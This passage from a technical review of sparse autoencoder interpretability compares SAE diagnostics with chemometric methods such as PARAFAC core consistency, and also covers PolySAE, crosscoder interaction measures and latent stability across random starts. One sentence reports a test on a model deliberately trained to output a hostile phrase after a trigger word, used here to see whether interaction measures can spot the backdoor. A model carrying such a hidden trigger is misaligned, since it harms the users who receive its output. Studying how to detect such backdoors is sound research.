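This is good evidence about TopK dictionaries, but duplicates are least likely in them because the TopK rule penalises duplicates. We can infer little from it about dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, where a similar count would be more informative.

### Freedom between encoder and decoder

An SAE is also free to rescale each latent by shrinking its codes and lengthening its decoder direction to match. Researchers control this either by fixing the length of the decoder directions or by multiplying each code in the penalty by the length of its direction. Dorrell proves that the two methods have the same best solutions, apart from scale, so if one gives better dictionaries, it must be because it trains better. In a TopK dictionary, rescaling a single latent changes its rank among the others, so this freedom exists only if all the latents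 are rescaled together.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, examine a different degree of freedom, the relation between a latent's encoder weights w and its decoder direction d, which they score as w · d. If a latent without a bias must reconstruct an activation zd alone, its code is w · zd, which equals z only if w · d = 1. With d = (1, 0) and w = (0.2, 3), the score is 0.2, and the latent recovers only a fifth of an activation along d. In existing dictionaries, the scores clustered near 1 and near 0. Latents with higher scores were more likely to appear in a larger dictionary (a correlation of 0.65) and were somewhat easier to interpret (0.32).

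Aligned training sets every score to 1 by computing the encoder weights from a free vector v:

w = v + d (1 − v · d) / ‖d‖²

In the example, v = (0.2, 3) becomes w = (1, 3). Rescaling doesn't change w · d, so the constraint can't remove the rescaling freedom. Brzozowski and Chung use the length-weighted penalty to remove it. The constraint fixes only one number per latent, though they describe it as removing a rotational freedom. On Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, each row of encoder weights still has 2,303 free dimensions.

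Aligned training nevertheless brought broad practical gains. Brzozowski and Chung trained dictionaries with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. At equal sparsity, aligned SAEs with an L1 penalty reconstructed better than standard ones at every size and penalty strength. About 20 per cent of the latents in a standard dictionary of 4,000 never activated, and aligned training cut this to nearly zero. Weight tying, a stricter rule that makes w and d identical, also reduced inactive latents but made reconstruction worse. In a test of removing an unwanted attribute, such as gender, from a classifier of professions, aligned training always did better on Pythia-160M, but standard training did slightly better on Gemma 2 2B when about 110 or fewer latents were active per token. Aligned dictionaries were also more similar across random starts.

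Latents can cancel each other even when their alignment scores are good. With encoder weights of about (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5), the decoder directions (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995) give both latents a score of 1. On the activation (1, 0), both codes are still 5, and the second coordinates of the latents' contributions still cancel.

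## Testing whether factors combine as the model assumes

A pairwise test compares the vectors of two factors but doesn't test how the model combines them. In PARAFAC, vectors combine only within their own factor. Chemists test this rule with a score called core consistency, which they compute by allowing any of the fitted factors to combine with any other. A few lines of algebra show that the score doesn't transfer to a large dictionary, but two methods published in 2026 can test whether latents interact.

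### How core consistency works

The analyst first fits a PARAFAC model and keeps its three matrices of vectors, A, B and C. The next step puts these matrices into a Tucker model and finds the core array G that minimises

Σ_ijk (x_ijk − Σ_p Σ_q Σ_r g_pqr a_ip b_jq c_kr)²

Because A, B and C stay fixed, this is ordinary regression. Tsitsikas and Papalexakis (2018), in *The Core Consistency of a Compressed Tensor*, write the solution as

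G = X ×₁ A⁺ ×₂ B⁺ ×₃ C⁺

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, the matrix that solves a least-squares problem with A, and ×₁ means multiplication along the first mode. If PARAFAC's rule holds, G should be close to T, the array with ones in the cells where p = q = r and zeros everywhere else. For F factors the score is

CC = 100 (1 − ‖G − T‖² / F)

where ‖G − T‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all cells. The highest possible score is 100, and there is no lower limit. A model with one factor always scores 100, as Papalexakis (2015), in *Automatic Unsupervised Tensor Mining with Quality Assessment*, points out, because its core has a single cell and the PARAFAC fit has already found the best value for it.

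The worked example in TLViz's *Core consistency* uses a standard fluorescence dataset from solutions of three amino acids. The score is 99.8 with three factors and below zero with four. The four-factor core has many large off-diagonal values, some linking two factors and some linking three. Only noise is left for the fourth factor to fit, and noise does not have the form of one emission profile times one excitation profile times one set of scores. Letting the factors mix therefore helps the model fit the noise, which moves the core away from T.

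The score also reacts strongly to degeneracy. Take the pair of cancelling factors n u⊗u⊗u and −n a⊗a⊗a, where u = a + b/n, which approximate the array X = a⊗a⊗b + a⊗b⊗a + b⊗a⊗a. Since b = n(u − a), X can be written exactly as

X = n (a⊗a⊗u + a⊗u⊗a + u⊗a⊗a − 3 a⊗a⊗a)

If each factor's size and sign are shared equally among its three vectors, the core has ones in three off-diagonal cells, and its diagonal cells are 0 and 3 instead of 1 and 1. The squared differences add up to 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, so the score is 100 (1 − 8/2) = −300 for any n. At n = 10 the pair already explains 99 per cent of the squared size of X, so a free core could improve the fit by only one percentage point. Core consistency measures how far the core moves, so the score can be very low even when the fit hardly improves.

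The off-diagonal cells depend on how the software divides a factor's size among its vectors. In this example, doubling the first factor's vector in one mode and halving it in another leaves the fit unchanged but lowers the score from −300 to about −412. Scores are comparable only between models that use the same scaling convention.

### How the score falls as models grow

A core with F factors has F³ − F cells off the diagonal, but the formula divides their total by only F. Suppose that every diagonal cell is exactly 1 and every other cell is 0.1. The score is then

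100 (1 − 0.01 (F³ − F) / F) = 101 − F²

Some software divides by ‖G‖² instead of F, which slows the fall:

| Factors | Off-diagonal cells | Score, dividing by F | Score, dividing by ‖G‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 97 | 97 |
| 10 | 990 | 1 | 50 |
| 20 | 7,980 | −299 | 20 |

The individual departures from T are equally small in all three models. For 16,384 factors, the first version of the score would be about −268 million.

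TLViz lists this effect as one of four situations where even the best model may score low. The other three are very noisy data, data that depart from the PARAFAC model but still yield useful factors, and data with structured noise that needs its own factor for the other factors to be correct.

Recommended cut-offs for the core consistency score vary. Eigenvector's *Corcondia*, the documentation for a commercial version of the check, treats scores well below 70 to 90 as a warning. Papalexakis gives 50 as the usual cut-off for chemical data, but accepts scores of 20 or more for the large, sparse arrays common in data mining. *Core consistency diagnostic aided by reconstruction error* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2013) found that the best threshold rises with the signal-to-noise ratio, so one cut-off won't suit both a clean laboratory mixture and a noisy field sample.

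Larger models also take more computation to check. *tHoops* (Papalexakis and Pelechrinis, 2017), an analysis of basketball data, notes that the direct regression uses a table with one row per data cell and one column per core cell. For 1,000 tokens, eight layers, 1,024 neurons and 100 factors, that is about 8 million rows and a million columns. The formula with pseudoinverses avoids this table by treating one mode at a time, but it needs complete data. When chemists delete scattered light, their data have missing cells, and the R documentation for *feemcorcondia* warns that the full regression then grows with the cube of the number of factors.

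### Its record with chemical data

Rasmus Bro described the score in his 1998 thesis, and he and Henk Kiers published it in 2003 in *A new efficient method for determining the number of components in PARAFAC models*. They found that it worked well on several kinds of real data, but they couldn't fully explain some of their simulation results and called the theoretical understanding of the score incomplete. Eigenvector still describes it as an ad hoc method that works better on real data than on simulated data and doesn't prove how many factors there are.

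On well-behaved data, the score drops abruptly from good to bad. Tsitsikas and Papalexakis used fluorescence measurements of sugar samples, a 268 × 44 × 7 array whose trilinear structure chemists had verified. The score falls from near 100 to near 0 at around three factors. When they randomly compressed the array, the scores for one, two, four and five factors hardly changed, even with the first two modes cut to a few per cent of their size. Only the three-factor score was unstable, which is a problem because an analyst choosing the number of factors most needs a reliable score near the drop.

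The check works much less well on organic matter from natural waters. Published models with high scores tend to have only two to four factors, and many of these have odd spectra. Models with five or more factors often score low or below zero, even when their residuals look random and refits on separate parts of the data agree. One likely reason is that such water probably contains many fluorophores at low concentrations, so no exact number of factors is correct. Two other likely reasons are that some factors nearly always rise and fall together, and that traces of scattered light are hard to remove without losing real signal.

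Halberg, Bevilacqua and Rinnan (2023), in *Is core consistency a too conservative diagnostic?*, conclude that core consistency is too conservative for food and drink, which also contain many fluorescent substances. They advise analysts to use other diagnostics as well and, above all, to check that the excitation and emission loadings make chemical sense.

This record makes a low score weak evidence against a model of a complicated sample. A high score is stronger evidence about the rule it tests, but it is little evidence that the model has enough factors. A model that merges two real substances into one factor may need no mixing, and a one-factor model scores 100 on any data. The entry *core consistency diagnostic* in IUPAC's international glossary for chemists gives a suitably narrow definition of an appropriate model, as one whose components mainly reflect low-rank, trilinear variation.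 This does not require each component to be a single substance.

### Why the score is empty for two modes

Henrion and Andersson (1999), in *A new criterion for simple-structure transformations of core arrays*, explain that the core of a two-way analysis can always be made diagonal, so the interactions between factors can always be reduced to zero. With three or more modes this is generally impossible. For a least-squares fit, the result is even simpler. A two-way Tucker model is AGBᵀ, and its best core is

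G = A⁺ X B (BᵀB)⁻¹

In a least-squares fit, the scores are the regression of the data on the loadings, so A = X B (BᵀB)⁻¹. Substituting this gives

G = A⁺ A = I

as long as no column of A is a combination of the others. The core is the identity matrix and the score is 100 for any data. The intuitive reason is that AG is just another matrix of scores. If it fitted better than A, the original fit would have used it. In the example of two fluorophores measured at one excitation wavelength, the true spectra and their meaningless sum and difference would both score 100.

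An SAE doesn't compute its codes by least squares, so its core can differ from the identity. But an overcomplete dictionary creates another problem, because many different cores then fit equally well. The three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) add up to zero when weighted by 1, 1 and −1.41, so adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1.41) to any row of G leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The pseudoinverse picks the smallest of these cores. If a dictionary with F latents rebuilds activations of n neurons perfectly, and no latent's codes are a combination of the others', that core is a projection matrix of rank n, which gives

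CC = 100 n / F

An SAE with 4,096 neurons and 32,768 latents would therefore score 12.5 if its reconstruction were perfect, whether or not its latents matched anything in the network, because the score would depend only on the width of the dictionary.

### What can be salvaged

One way to obtain a determined core is to examine a few latents at a time. An analyst could choose ten latents that often fire together, keep the tokens on which they do, and subtract the contributions of all the others. Ten directions among several thousand neurons will almost always be independent, so the core has a single solution. What it measures is the quality of the encoder. For example, suppose the right codes for two latents are z₁ and z₂, but the encoder returns z₁ and z₂ + 0.2z₁. The best core corrects the leak:

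G = [1 −0.2; 0 1]

The score is 98, and the off-diagonal cell shows which latent leaks into which. This could be a useful check, but a leak in the encoder is not an interaction between features.

Core consistency keeps its original meaning only for an array with a real third mode, such as tokens × layers × neurons, and only for a few factors. Papalexakis and Pelechrinis note that it can't assess more factors than the shortest mode has entries. With eight layers, even a perfect ten-factor PARAFAC model would score 80, for the same reason that the overcomplete dictionary scored 12.5. For eight factors or fewer, the score would test whether each feature keeps one direction and fixed relative strengths across the layers.

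A feature whose direction drifts would complicate this test, because PARAFAC has to split it into factors with nearly identical scores. With two layers, two directions and exactly identical scores, core consistency computed with the pseudoinverse is 50, even though the fit is perfect. A little noise makes the two score vectors no longer exactly proportional, and core consistency becomes very sensitive to how they differ.

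Block term decomposition is more flexible and suits drifting features better. Each factor has one vector along one mode and a low-rank matrix across the other two. A crosscoder latent has this form, with one activation per token and a table of decoder weights over layers and neurons. *Core consistency diagnosis for Block Term Decomposition in rank (L_r, L_r, 1)* (2023) extends core consistency to such models. The size limit remains, because the tables' ranks can't add up to more than the number of layers if the core is to be determined. Eight layers would allow four latents of rank 2, or one latent whose direction changes freely across layers. Nobody appears to have published a core consistency for latents of any kind.

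### Letting latents multiply in the decoder

A more practical approach is to add interactions to the SAE itself instead of using the core. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual encoder but lets the decoder use products of codes as well as their sum. Its motivating example is the word "Starbucks". A standard SAE can give the company its own latent, which hides its connection to stars and coffee, or it can activate a star latent and a coffee latent, as it would for a text that just mentions both. A product of the two codes could supply a separate direction for the combination.

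A free direction for each pair would be far too many. With 16,384 latents and 768 neurons, the directions would need about 100 billion weights. PolySAE first compresses the code z and then forms powers of the result:

p = Uᵀz

ĥ = b + C₁p + λ₂ C₂(p∘p) + λ₃ C₃(p∘p∘p)

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The linear term uses all the entries of p, while the squared and cubed terms use only the first few, typically 64. The columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. λ₂ and λ₃ are learned, and setting both to zero gives a standard SAE. On GPT-2 Small, the extra terms add about 3 per cent to the number of parameters.

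Suppose that on one entry of p the star latent has weight 0.5 and the coffee latent 0.4, and that both codes are 1. The entry is 0.9, and its square is

0.81 = 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.40

Only the 0.40 comes from the pair. The other 0.41 comes from each latent multiplied by itself, so the squared term also lets a single latent's contribution curve as its code grows. An improvement from the squared term therefore doesn't necessarily show that latents interact.

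Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE and standard SAEs on four language models with up to 2 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and they tried three rules for choosing the active ones. When classifiers used the single best latent for each of six text-classification tasks, PolySAE's average F1 score was higher than the standard SAE's in all 12 comparisons, by about 8 points on average. The gain ranged from 12 points on GPT-2 Small to less than 1 on Gemma 2 2B. When the classifiers could use five latents, the average gap narrowed to about 5.5 points. Part of the benefit therefore comes from one latent holding information that a standard SAE spreads over several.

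With PolySAE, the squared reconstruction error was slightly higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three and the same in two, and the network's prediction loss was almost unchanged. Allowing interactions therefore did not improve the fit, which by the chemists' criterion favours the ordinary SAE. The comparison is looser than core consistency, though, because Koromilas and colleagues trained every model from the beginning, so the latents changed along with the decoder. A test closer to core consistency would freeze a trained SAE's codes, fit only the added terms, and measure how much the error falls on new text.

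The source of the F1 gain is also uncertain. In an ablation on GPT-2 Small, a version with products but no compression scored 76.0. Compression lowered the score to 75.0, and the right-angle constraint on U raised it to 77.9. All three versions contain products, so the ablation doesn't test how well a compressed linear decoder would score without them. That test matters because factorized crosscoders reached similar scores on the same tasks without products of latents.

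Koromilas and colleagues tested the learned interactions directly by computing an interaction strength for each pair of latents from the decoder weights and comparing it with how often the two latents fire together. The correlation was 0.06, whereas the covariance of a standard SAE's activations had a correlation of 0.82 with the same counts. This makes it unlikely that the squared term simply records which latents often fire together. But the low correlation doesn't show that the term captures meaning, because random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

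Examples of strong pairs are more persuasive. The latents for stars and coffee interact on "Starbucks", and those for surgery and transgender topics interact on gender reassignment surgery. Of the roughly 292,000 pairs with appreciable interaction strength, GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 and gave 8,550 of those (12 per cent) a score above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. To interpret that rate, we would need to know how often the same model gives high scores to pairs with no learned interaction.

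In the steering experiment, Koromilas and colleagues added the directions of two latents to GPT-2's activations for each of 27 combined concepts and checked how highly the network then ranked the target word. Steering with "Canada" and "oil" produced "Keystone XL" with PolySAE's directions and "Trans Mountain" with a standard SAE's. PolySAE did better on 21 of the 27 concepts, which is good evidence that it learns more useful individual directions. But the added vector was the sum of the two linear directions, without the product term, so the experiment did not test the direction of the interaction.

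A related model, the bilinear autoencoder in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), multiplies neurons instead of latents, so its latents respond to which entries of an activation are large together. The activations (3, 1) and (−3, −1) have the same products, 9, 3 and 1, so the model can't distinguish an activation from its opposite. This helps where a standard SAE would use two opposed latents for one direction, but it is a drawback where the sign matters. Because the model multiplies neurons, it doesn't test whether the latents of an existing dictionary interact.

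### Latents that meet at the same neuron

Even if an activation is a sum of latents, the network may not process the latents separately. Much of its computation happens in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each MLP unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Suppose two latents contribute 3 and −2 to the sum at one neuron. Together they produce an output of 1, but processed separately they would produce 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The effect of one latent therefore depends on the other.

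*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure of this from the idea that a good explanation of a network should shorten a mathematical proof of how well the network performs. Running the network on every input is a complete proof, but a very long one. A shorter proof could use a crosscoder's latents to follow the computation from layer to layer, adding up the possible errors. One of these errors comes from treating the latents one at a time when the layer receives them all together.

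For MLP neuron k, the contribution of latent j is

c_kj = z_j (w_k · d_j)

where w_k holds the neuron's input weights and d_j is the latent's decoder direction at that layer. The latent with the largest contribution in absolute value is the dominant one, i. The interaction between it and any other latent j is

I_k(i, j) = ‖v_k‖ |c_kj| / N

where v_k holds the neuron's output weights and N is a normalising constant. Apart from the weights, this is just the size of the smaller contribution.

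The simplicity has a cost. If the two contributions are 3 and 2 instead of 3 and −2, ReLU returns 5, which is exactly the sum of the separate outputs, but the measure is the same in both cases. It records that two latents share a neuron, and this is only an upper limit on how much they interact there. The Shapley–Taylor index, an established measure from game theory, separates the cases. For two latents and no constant term it is

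ReLU(c₁ + c₂) − ReLU(c₁) − ReLU(c₂)

which is −2 for contributions of 3 and −2, and 0 for 3 and 2. Its cost grows exponentially with the number of latents, whereas the cost of the simpler measure grows only in proportion. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that experiments based on the two measures gave similar results, which suggests that the shortcut is acceptable on average in the model tested.

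The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 latents, about 20 of them active per token. At a typical MLP neuron, the dominant latent supplied 30 per cent of the total absolute contribution, whereas 20 equal latents would supply 5 per cent each. Most of the total still came from the other latents.

The training loss can penalise the contributions of all the latents except the dominant one. A mild penalty raised the dominant share from 30 to 60 per cent with essentially no increase in reconstruction error. The error was about 20 per cent higher at a share of 80 per cent, and about 25 per cent higher at 92 per cent. The trade-off looked similar across Pythia models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. GPT-4o's explanations of the latents were about as accurate with a strong penalty as without one.

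A more demanding test kept only the dominant latent's contribution at each MLP neuron for each token. In the middle layer, a standard crosscoder then retained 10 per cent of the performance of its full reconstruction, and a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63 per cent. Different neurons can have different dominant latents, so this does not mean that a single latent is enough for a whole layer. These percentages are also relative to each crosscoder's own full reconstruction, and at five times the moderate penalty, that reconstruction recovered only about half as much performance in this layer as the standard crosscoder's.

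The first step of the trade-off is the most relevant to whether latents are real. Two crosscoders reconstructed the same activations about equally well, but the dominant latent's share was twice as large in one as in the other. How much latents interact therefore depends partly on the dictionary, not just on the network. Reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either crosscoder, much as it gives no reason to prefer one rotation of a two-way model over another. An analyst who prefers the crosscoder with fewer interactions is assuming that the network's features are the ones its neurons handle separately. This assumption is plausible and makes the computation easier to follow, but the experiment doesn't test it.

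Pairs of latents whose directions have high cosine similarity are mostly near-duplicates, whereas pairs with high interaction also include latents with unrelated meanings that feed the same neurons, such as an adjective and a context in which it appears. Grouping the 1,536 latents by interaction gave 73 clusters. When shown examples from a cluster, GPT-4o identified which of five candidate latents belonged to it 66 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

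Another test used a version of the model trained to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger word. The trigger and part of the response showed unusually high interaction, even though the crosscoder's training text contained neither. This is an early result from one small model with an artificial fault.

So far the formula covers only MLPs. Attention layers and normalisation, the network's other main nonlinear steps, need their own formulas. The accumulated errors are also too large for a useful proof about a whole network, so for now the measure is a diagnostic for single layers.

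### Interaction in the reconstruction and in the computation

The three methods relax different rules, so their results can disagree without contradicting one another:

| Method | What stays fixed | What may combine | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core consistency | The fitted loadings and scores | Vectors of different factors across modes | Whether the data have PARAFAC's structure |
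| PolySAE | Nothing, since training starts afresh | Codes of two or three latents, multiplied together | Whether products help to describe activations |
| Crosscoder interaction metric | The crosscoder and the network | Contributions of latents at one MLP neuron | Whether the network processes latents separately |

Suppose an activation is exactly 2d₁ + d₂. Products of codes can't improve the reconstruction, so a well-trained PolySAE wouldn't use them. The two latents still interact strongly in the computation if a neuron in the next MLP receives 3 from the first and −2 from the second. Conversely, an earlier layer may have written a separate "Starbucks" direction into the activation, which a product of the star and coffee codes would help reconstruct. If a later neuron depends only on that direction and the crosscoder has a latent for it, that latent dominates the neuron and the interaction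 there is low.

If the goal is to describe activations with a dictionary, the relevant test is whether including products of factors reduces the error on new text. Tracing how a network reaches an answer requires the measure at the neurons, because even when a sum describes an activation perfectly, passing its terms through the next layer one at a time can still give the wrong result.

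## Refitting from different random starts

The checks so far examine a single fitted model. But fitting starts from random values, and a different start can lead to different factors, so chemists fit the same model to the same data many times and compare the results. Researchers have studied this check in SAEs more closely than any of the earlier ones. In most of their studies, about 30 to 80 per cent of latents recur across starts, depending on the network, the training rule and the definition of a match.

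### Why chemists fit a model many times

Alternating least squares never raises the error, but it can stop at a local minimum, where no small change reduces the error even though a better solution exists elsewhere. A chemist typically runs PARAFAC from ten or more random starts, keeps the solution with the lowest error and checks how many starts reached it. Suppose seven of ten runs leave 1.2 per cent of the squared data unexplained and three leave 1.9 per cent. If the seven runs give the same spectra, the chemist accepts them. If they give different spectra, the data don't determine the factors, as with rotational ambiguity. If only one run reaches the lowest error, the chemist needs more starts, or the model may have too many factors.

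SAE researchers use the fit error less than chemists do. Two SAEs with thousands of latents never reach exactly the same solution, so researchers count how many latents recur instead of selecting the best run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) attributes the differences to the many local minima of the training loss. Comparing errors is still useful, because a latent's absence from a run that fits clearly worse is only weak evidence against that latent.

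### Pairing the latents

Factors come out of each fit in an arbitrary order, so the analyst has to pair them up before comparing them. The usual measure of similarity is congruence, the cosine of the angle between two loadings or decoder directions:

cos(d, d′) = d · d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

With five PARAFAC factors the pairs are usually obvious, but with thousands of latents the analyst needs a rule. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other dictionary, even if several latents end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total congruence. Suppose latents 1 and 2 in one dictionary have these congruences with latents A and B in another:

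| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both latents with A. The Hungarian algorithm pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, even though 1 and A are the closest pair in the table, because this gives a total similarity of 1.1 rather than 1.0. With a cut-off of 0.7, two latents recur under nearest-neighbour matching and only one under the Hungarian algorithm.

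Such conflicts are rare in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that 98 per cent of the latents matched by either rule were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of recurring latents with either rule. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less computation, which matters when comparing many runs.

Some researchers count the latents that pass a cut-off, and others average the congruence over all pairs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose the average as a standard consistency score:

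PW-MCC = (1/F) max_π Σ_i |cos(d_i, d′_π(i))|

Here F is the number of latents and π ranges over the one-to-one pairings. A score of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner, or that four fifths have a similarity of 0.97 and the rest have one of 0.12. Real SAEs look more like the second case. Paulo and Belrose found two groups, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs.

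### A cut-off of 0.95 or 0.7

Chemists commonly treat two spectra as the same if their congruence is at least 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Most SAE studies accept 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. The square of the congruence is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is 90 per cent at 0.95 and 49 per cent at 0.7.

With the looser cut-off, latents in runs 1 and 3 can both match the same latent in run 2 and still be at right angles to each other. This can happen if each is 46 degrees from the run 2 latent. With a cut-off of 0.95, they would be at most 36 degrees apart.

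A cut-off of 0.7 also can't detect two latents rotating within their plane. If two latents at right angles rotate by φ, each new direction's highest absolute congruence with the old ones is the larger of |cos φ| and |sin φ|, which is never below 0.707. For example, one run might produce the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each latent in the second run is an equal mixture of the two in the first, but all of them count as recurring. A cut-off of 0.95 rejects any rotation between 18 and 72 degrees.

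Chemists need a strict cut-off partly because spectra are smooth and never negative, so even unrelated spectra can be fairly similar. The two emission spectra in the two-fluorophore example have a congruence of 0.47. Decoder directions can point anywhere in a space of hundreds of dimensions, so unrelated ones are much less similar by chance.

### What chance would give

The congruence of two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 0.036. The average absolute congruence is √(2/(πd)), which is 0.029 here. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) uses this formula as a baseline.

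In a comparison between dictionaries, each latent takes the best of many candidates. The largest of 16,384 draws from a normal distribution is typically 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the best congruence by chance is about

3.9 × 0.036 ≈ 0.14

Two dictionaries of this size have 268 million pairs of latents. If the latents pointed in random directions, the most similar pair would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.21, and the probability that a given pair exceeds 0.7 would be about 10^−114.

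This calculation assumes that the directions spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. If both dictionaries instead had 16,384 random directions in the same 20-dimensional subspace, each latent would have about three matches above 0.7 by chance. A match at 0.7 is therefore weaker evidence if the latents occupy only a small part of the space.

Lim and colleagues tested for chance matches between real dictionaries by rotating one of them at random. The rotation preserved the angles between that dictionary's latents but destroyed any correspondence with the other dictionary, and no pair then passed 0.7. But the rotation also moves any subspace the two dictionaries share, so the test can't rule out chance matches within such a subspace.

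Average scores also need a chance baseline. In a synthetic test with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues found that a TopK SAE recovered the directions with an average congruence of 0.97, while a standard SAE with an L1 penalty scored 0.63. Two random sets of 16 directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6 after one-to-one pairing, so the standard SAE did little better than chance.

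### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They call a latent shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both match it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a congruence of at least 0.7. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs of about 131,000 latents shared only 30 per cent. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs of 32,768 latents shared 42 per cent.

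They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, 35 per cent of the latents in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some latents may stay unmatched however many runs are added. Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Predictions of where it would fire, based on a description of it, scored 0.87 out of 1, although its congruence with its partner in the other run was only 0.10.

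Song and colleagues reported a more hopeful result on the same model, a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This is compatible with the 42 per cent because they averaged congruences, ignored the encoder, used half as many latents at a different site in the network, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. In their data, 83 per cent of pairs had a congruence above 0.58. They also asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the explanations of paired latents were. The ratings averaged 8.3 for those pairs and 1.7 for the least congruent ones, so congruence does reflect meaning.

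Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each latent's probability of reappearing:

p̂ = (other runs with a match at 0.7 or above) / 95

Lim and colleagues trained their Pythia-70M dictionaries from three random starts at each k, the number of active latents per token. They call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, which here means it had a match in both of the other runs, and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05. At k = 64, 52 per cent of latents were stable, 10 per cent were unstable, and 38 per cent were in between.

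| Study | Network | Latents | Runs | Requirement | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 2 | Encoder and decoder match | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 2 | Encoder and decoder match | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, k = 64 | 16,384 | 96 | Decoder matches in 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, k = 64 | 8,192 | 3 | Decoder matches in both other runs | 64% |
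| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, k = 128 | 8,192 | 3 | Decoder matches in both other runs | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, k = 256 | 8,192 | 3 | Decoder matches in both other runs | 3% |

The last column mixes different definitions. A latent with a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in each run would match in both of two other runs 56 per cent of the time, but it would almost never match in 91 of 95 runs. Barez and colleagues, summarising the field, say that often fewer than half of the features remain the same.

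Latents that fire rarely are less likely to recur across random starts. In Song and colleagues' data, average congruence was 0.51 for latents that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times per million. Larger dictionaries also share a smaller proportion of their latents across starts, according to Paulo and Belrose. Longer training reduces the unstable share, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that it levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens.

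Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that TopK dictionaries became less stable as k rose. Song and colleagues report that consistency suffers when k is too small as well as when it is too large. They adapt a classical theorem that offers a partial explanation for the harm done by a large k. The theorem requires that no two codes with k active latents give the same reconstruction. If codes can take either sign, any 2k decoder directions must then be linearly independent, which is impossible when 2k exceeds the number of neurons. Pythia-70M has 512 neurons per layer, so k = 256 is the largest value for which the condition could hold. Training also failed at that value, with 69 per cent of the latents never firing. Even among latents that fired often enough to measure, only about 16 per cent were stable.

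Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. The data from Gerasimov and colleagues support Paulo and Belrose. With about 62 active latents, 81 per cent of the latents in an L1 dictionary were stable, but the dictionary explained only 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. In Song and colleagues' experiments, many latents in the L1 dictionary hardly ever fired, which lowered its average stability and may explain part of the disagreement.

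Refitting is useful even when latents look meaningful, as a control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues shows. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Many latents still received high scores for their automatic explanations, but the share that was stable across refits fell sharply.

### What the unstable latents contain

The unstable latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries mattered much less to the network than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large, because unstable latents fire less than half as often. Removing the unstable sets reduced explained variance only slightly and caused a modest change in the network's prediction loss. Removing the smaller stable sets worsened both measures far more.

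Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4 per cent for unstable latents and 32 per cent for stable ones. Using the explanation alone, GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable 88 per cent of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents captured another run's unstable latents almost as well as that other run's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run also worked about as well in others. The unstable latents therefore point in characteristic directions, even though few of them recur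 individually.

However, the unstable latents span a large region. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the directions use, was about 60 to 65 per cent of the 768 available, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. Part of this gap is expected, because there are fewer unstable latents and a smaller set of directions fills a space less evenly. A subspace of more than 450 dimensions is also too large for matches at 0.7 to arise by chance. If the unstable latents do rotate among themselves, they probably do so within many smaller groups, which this analysis doesn't separate.

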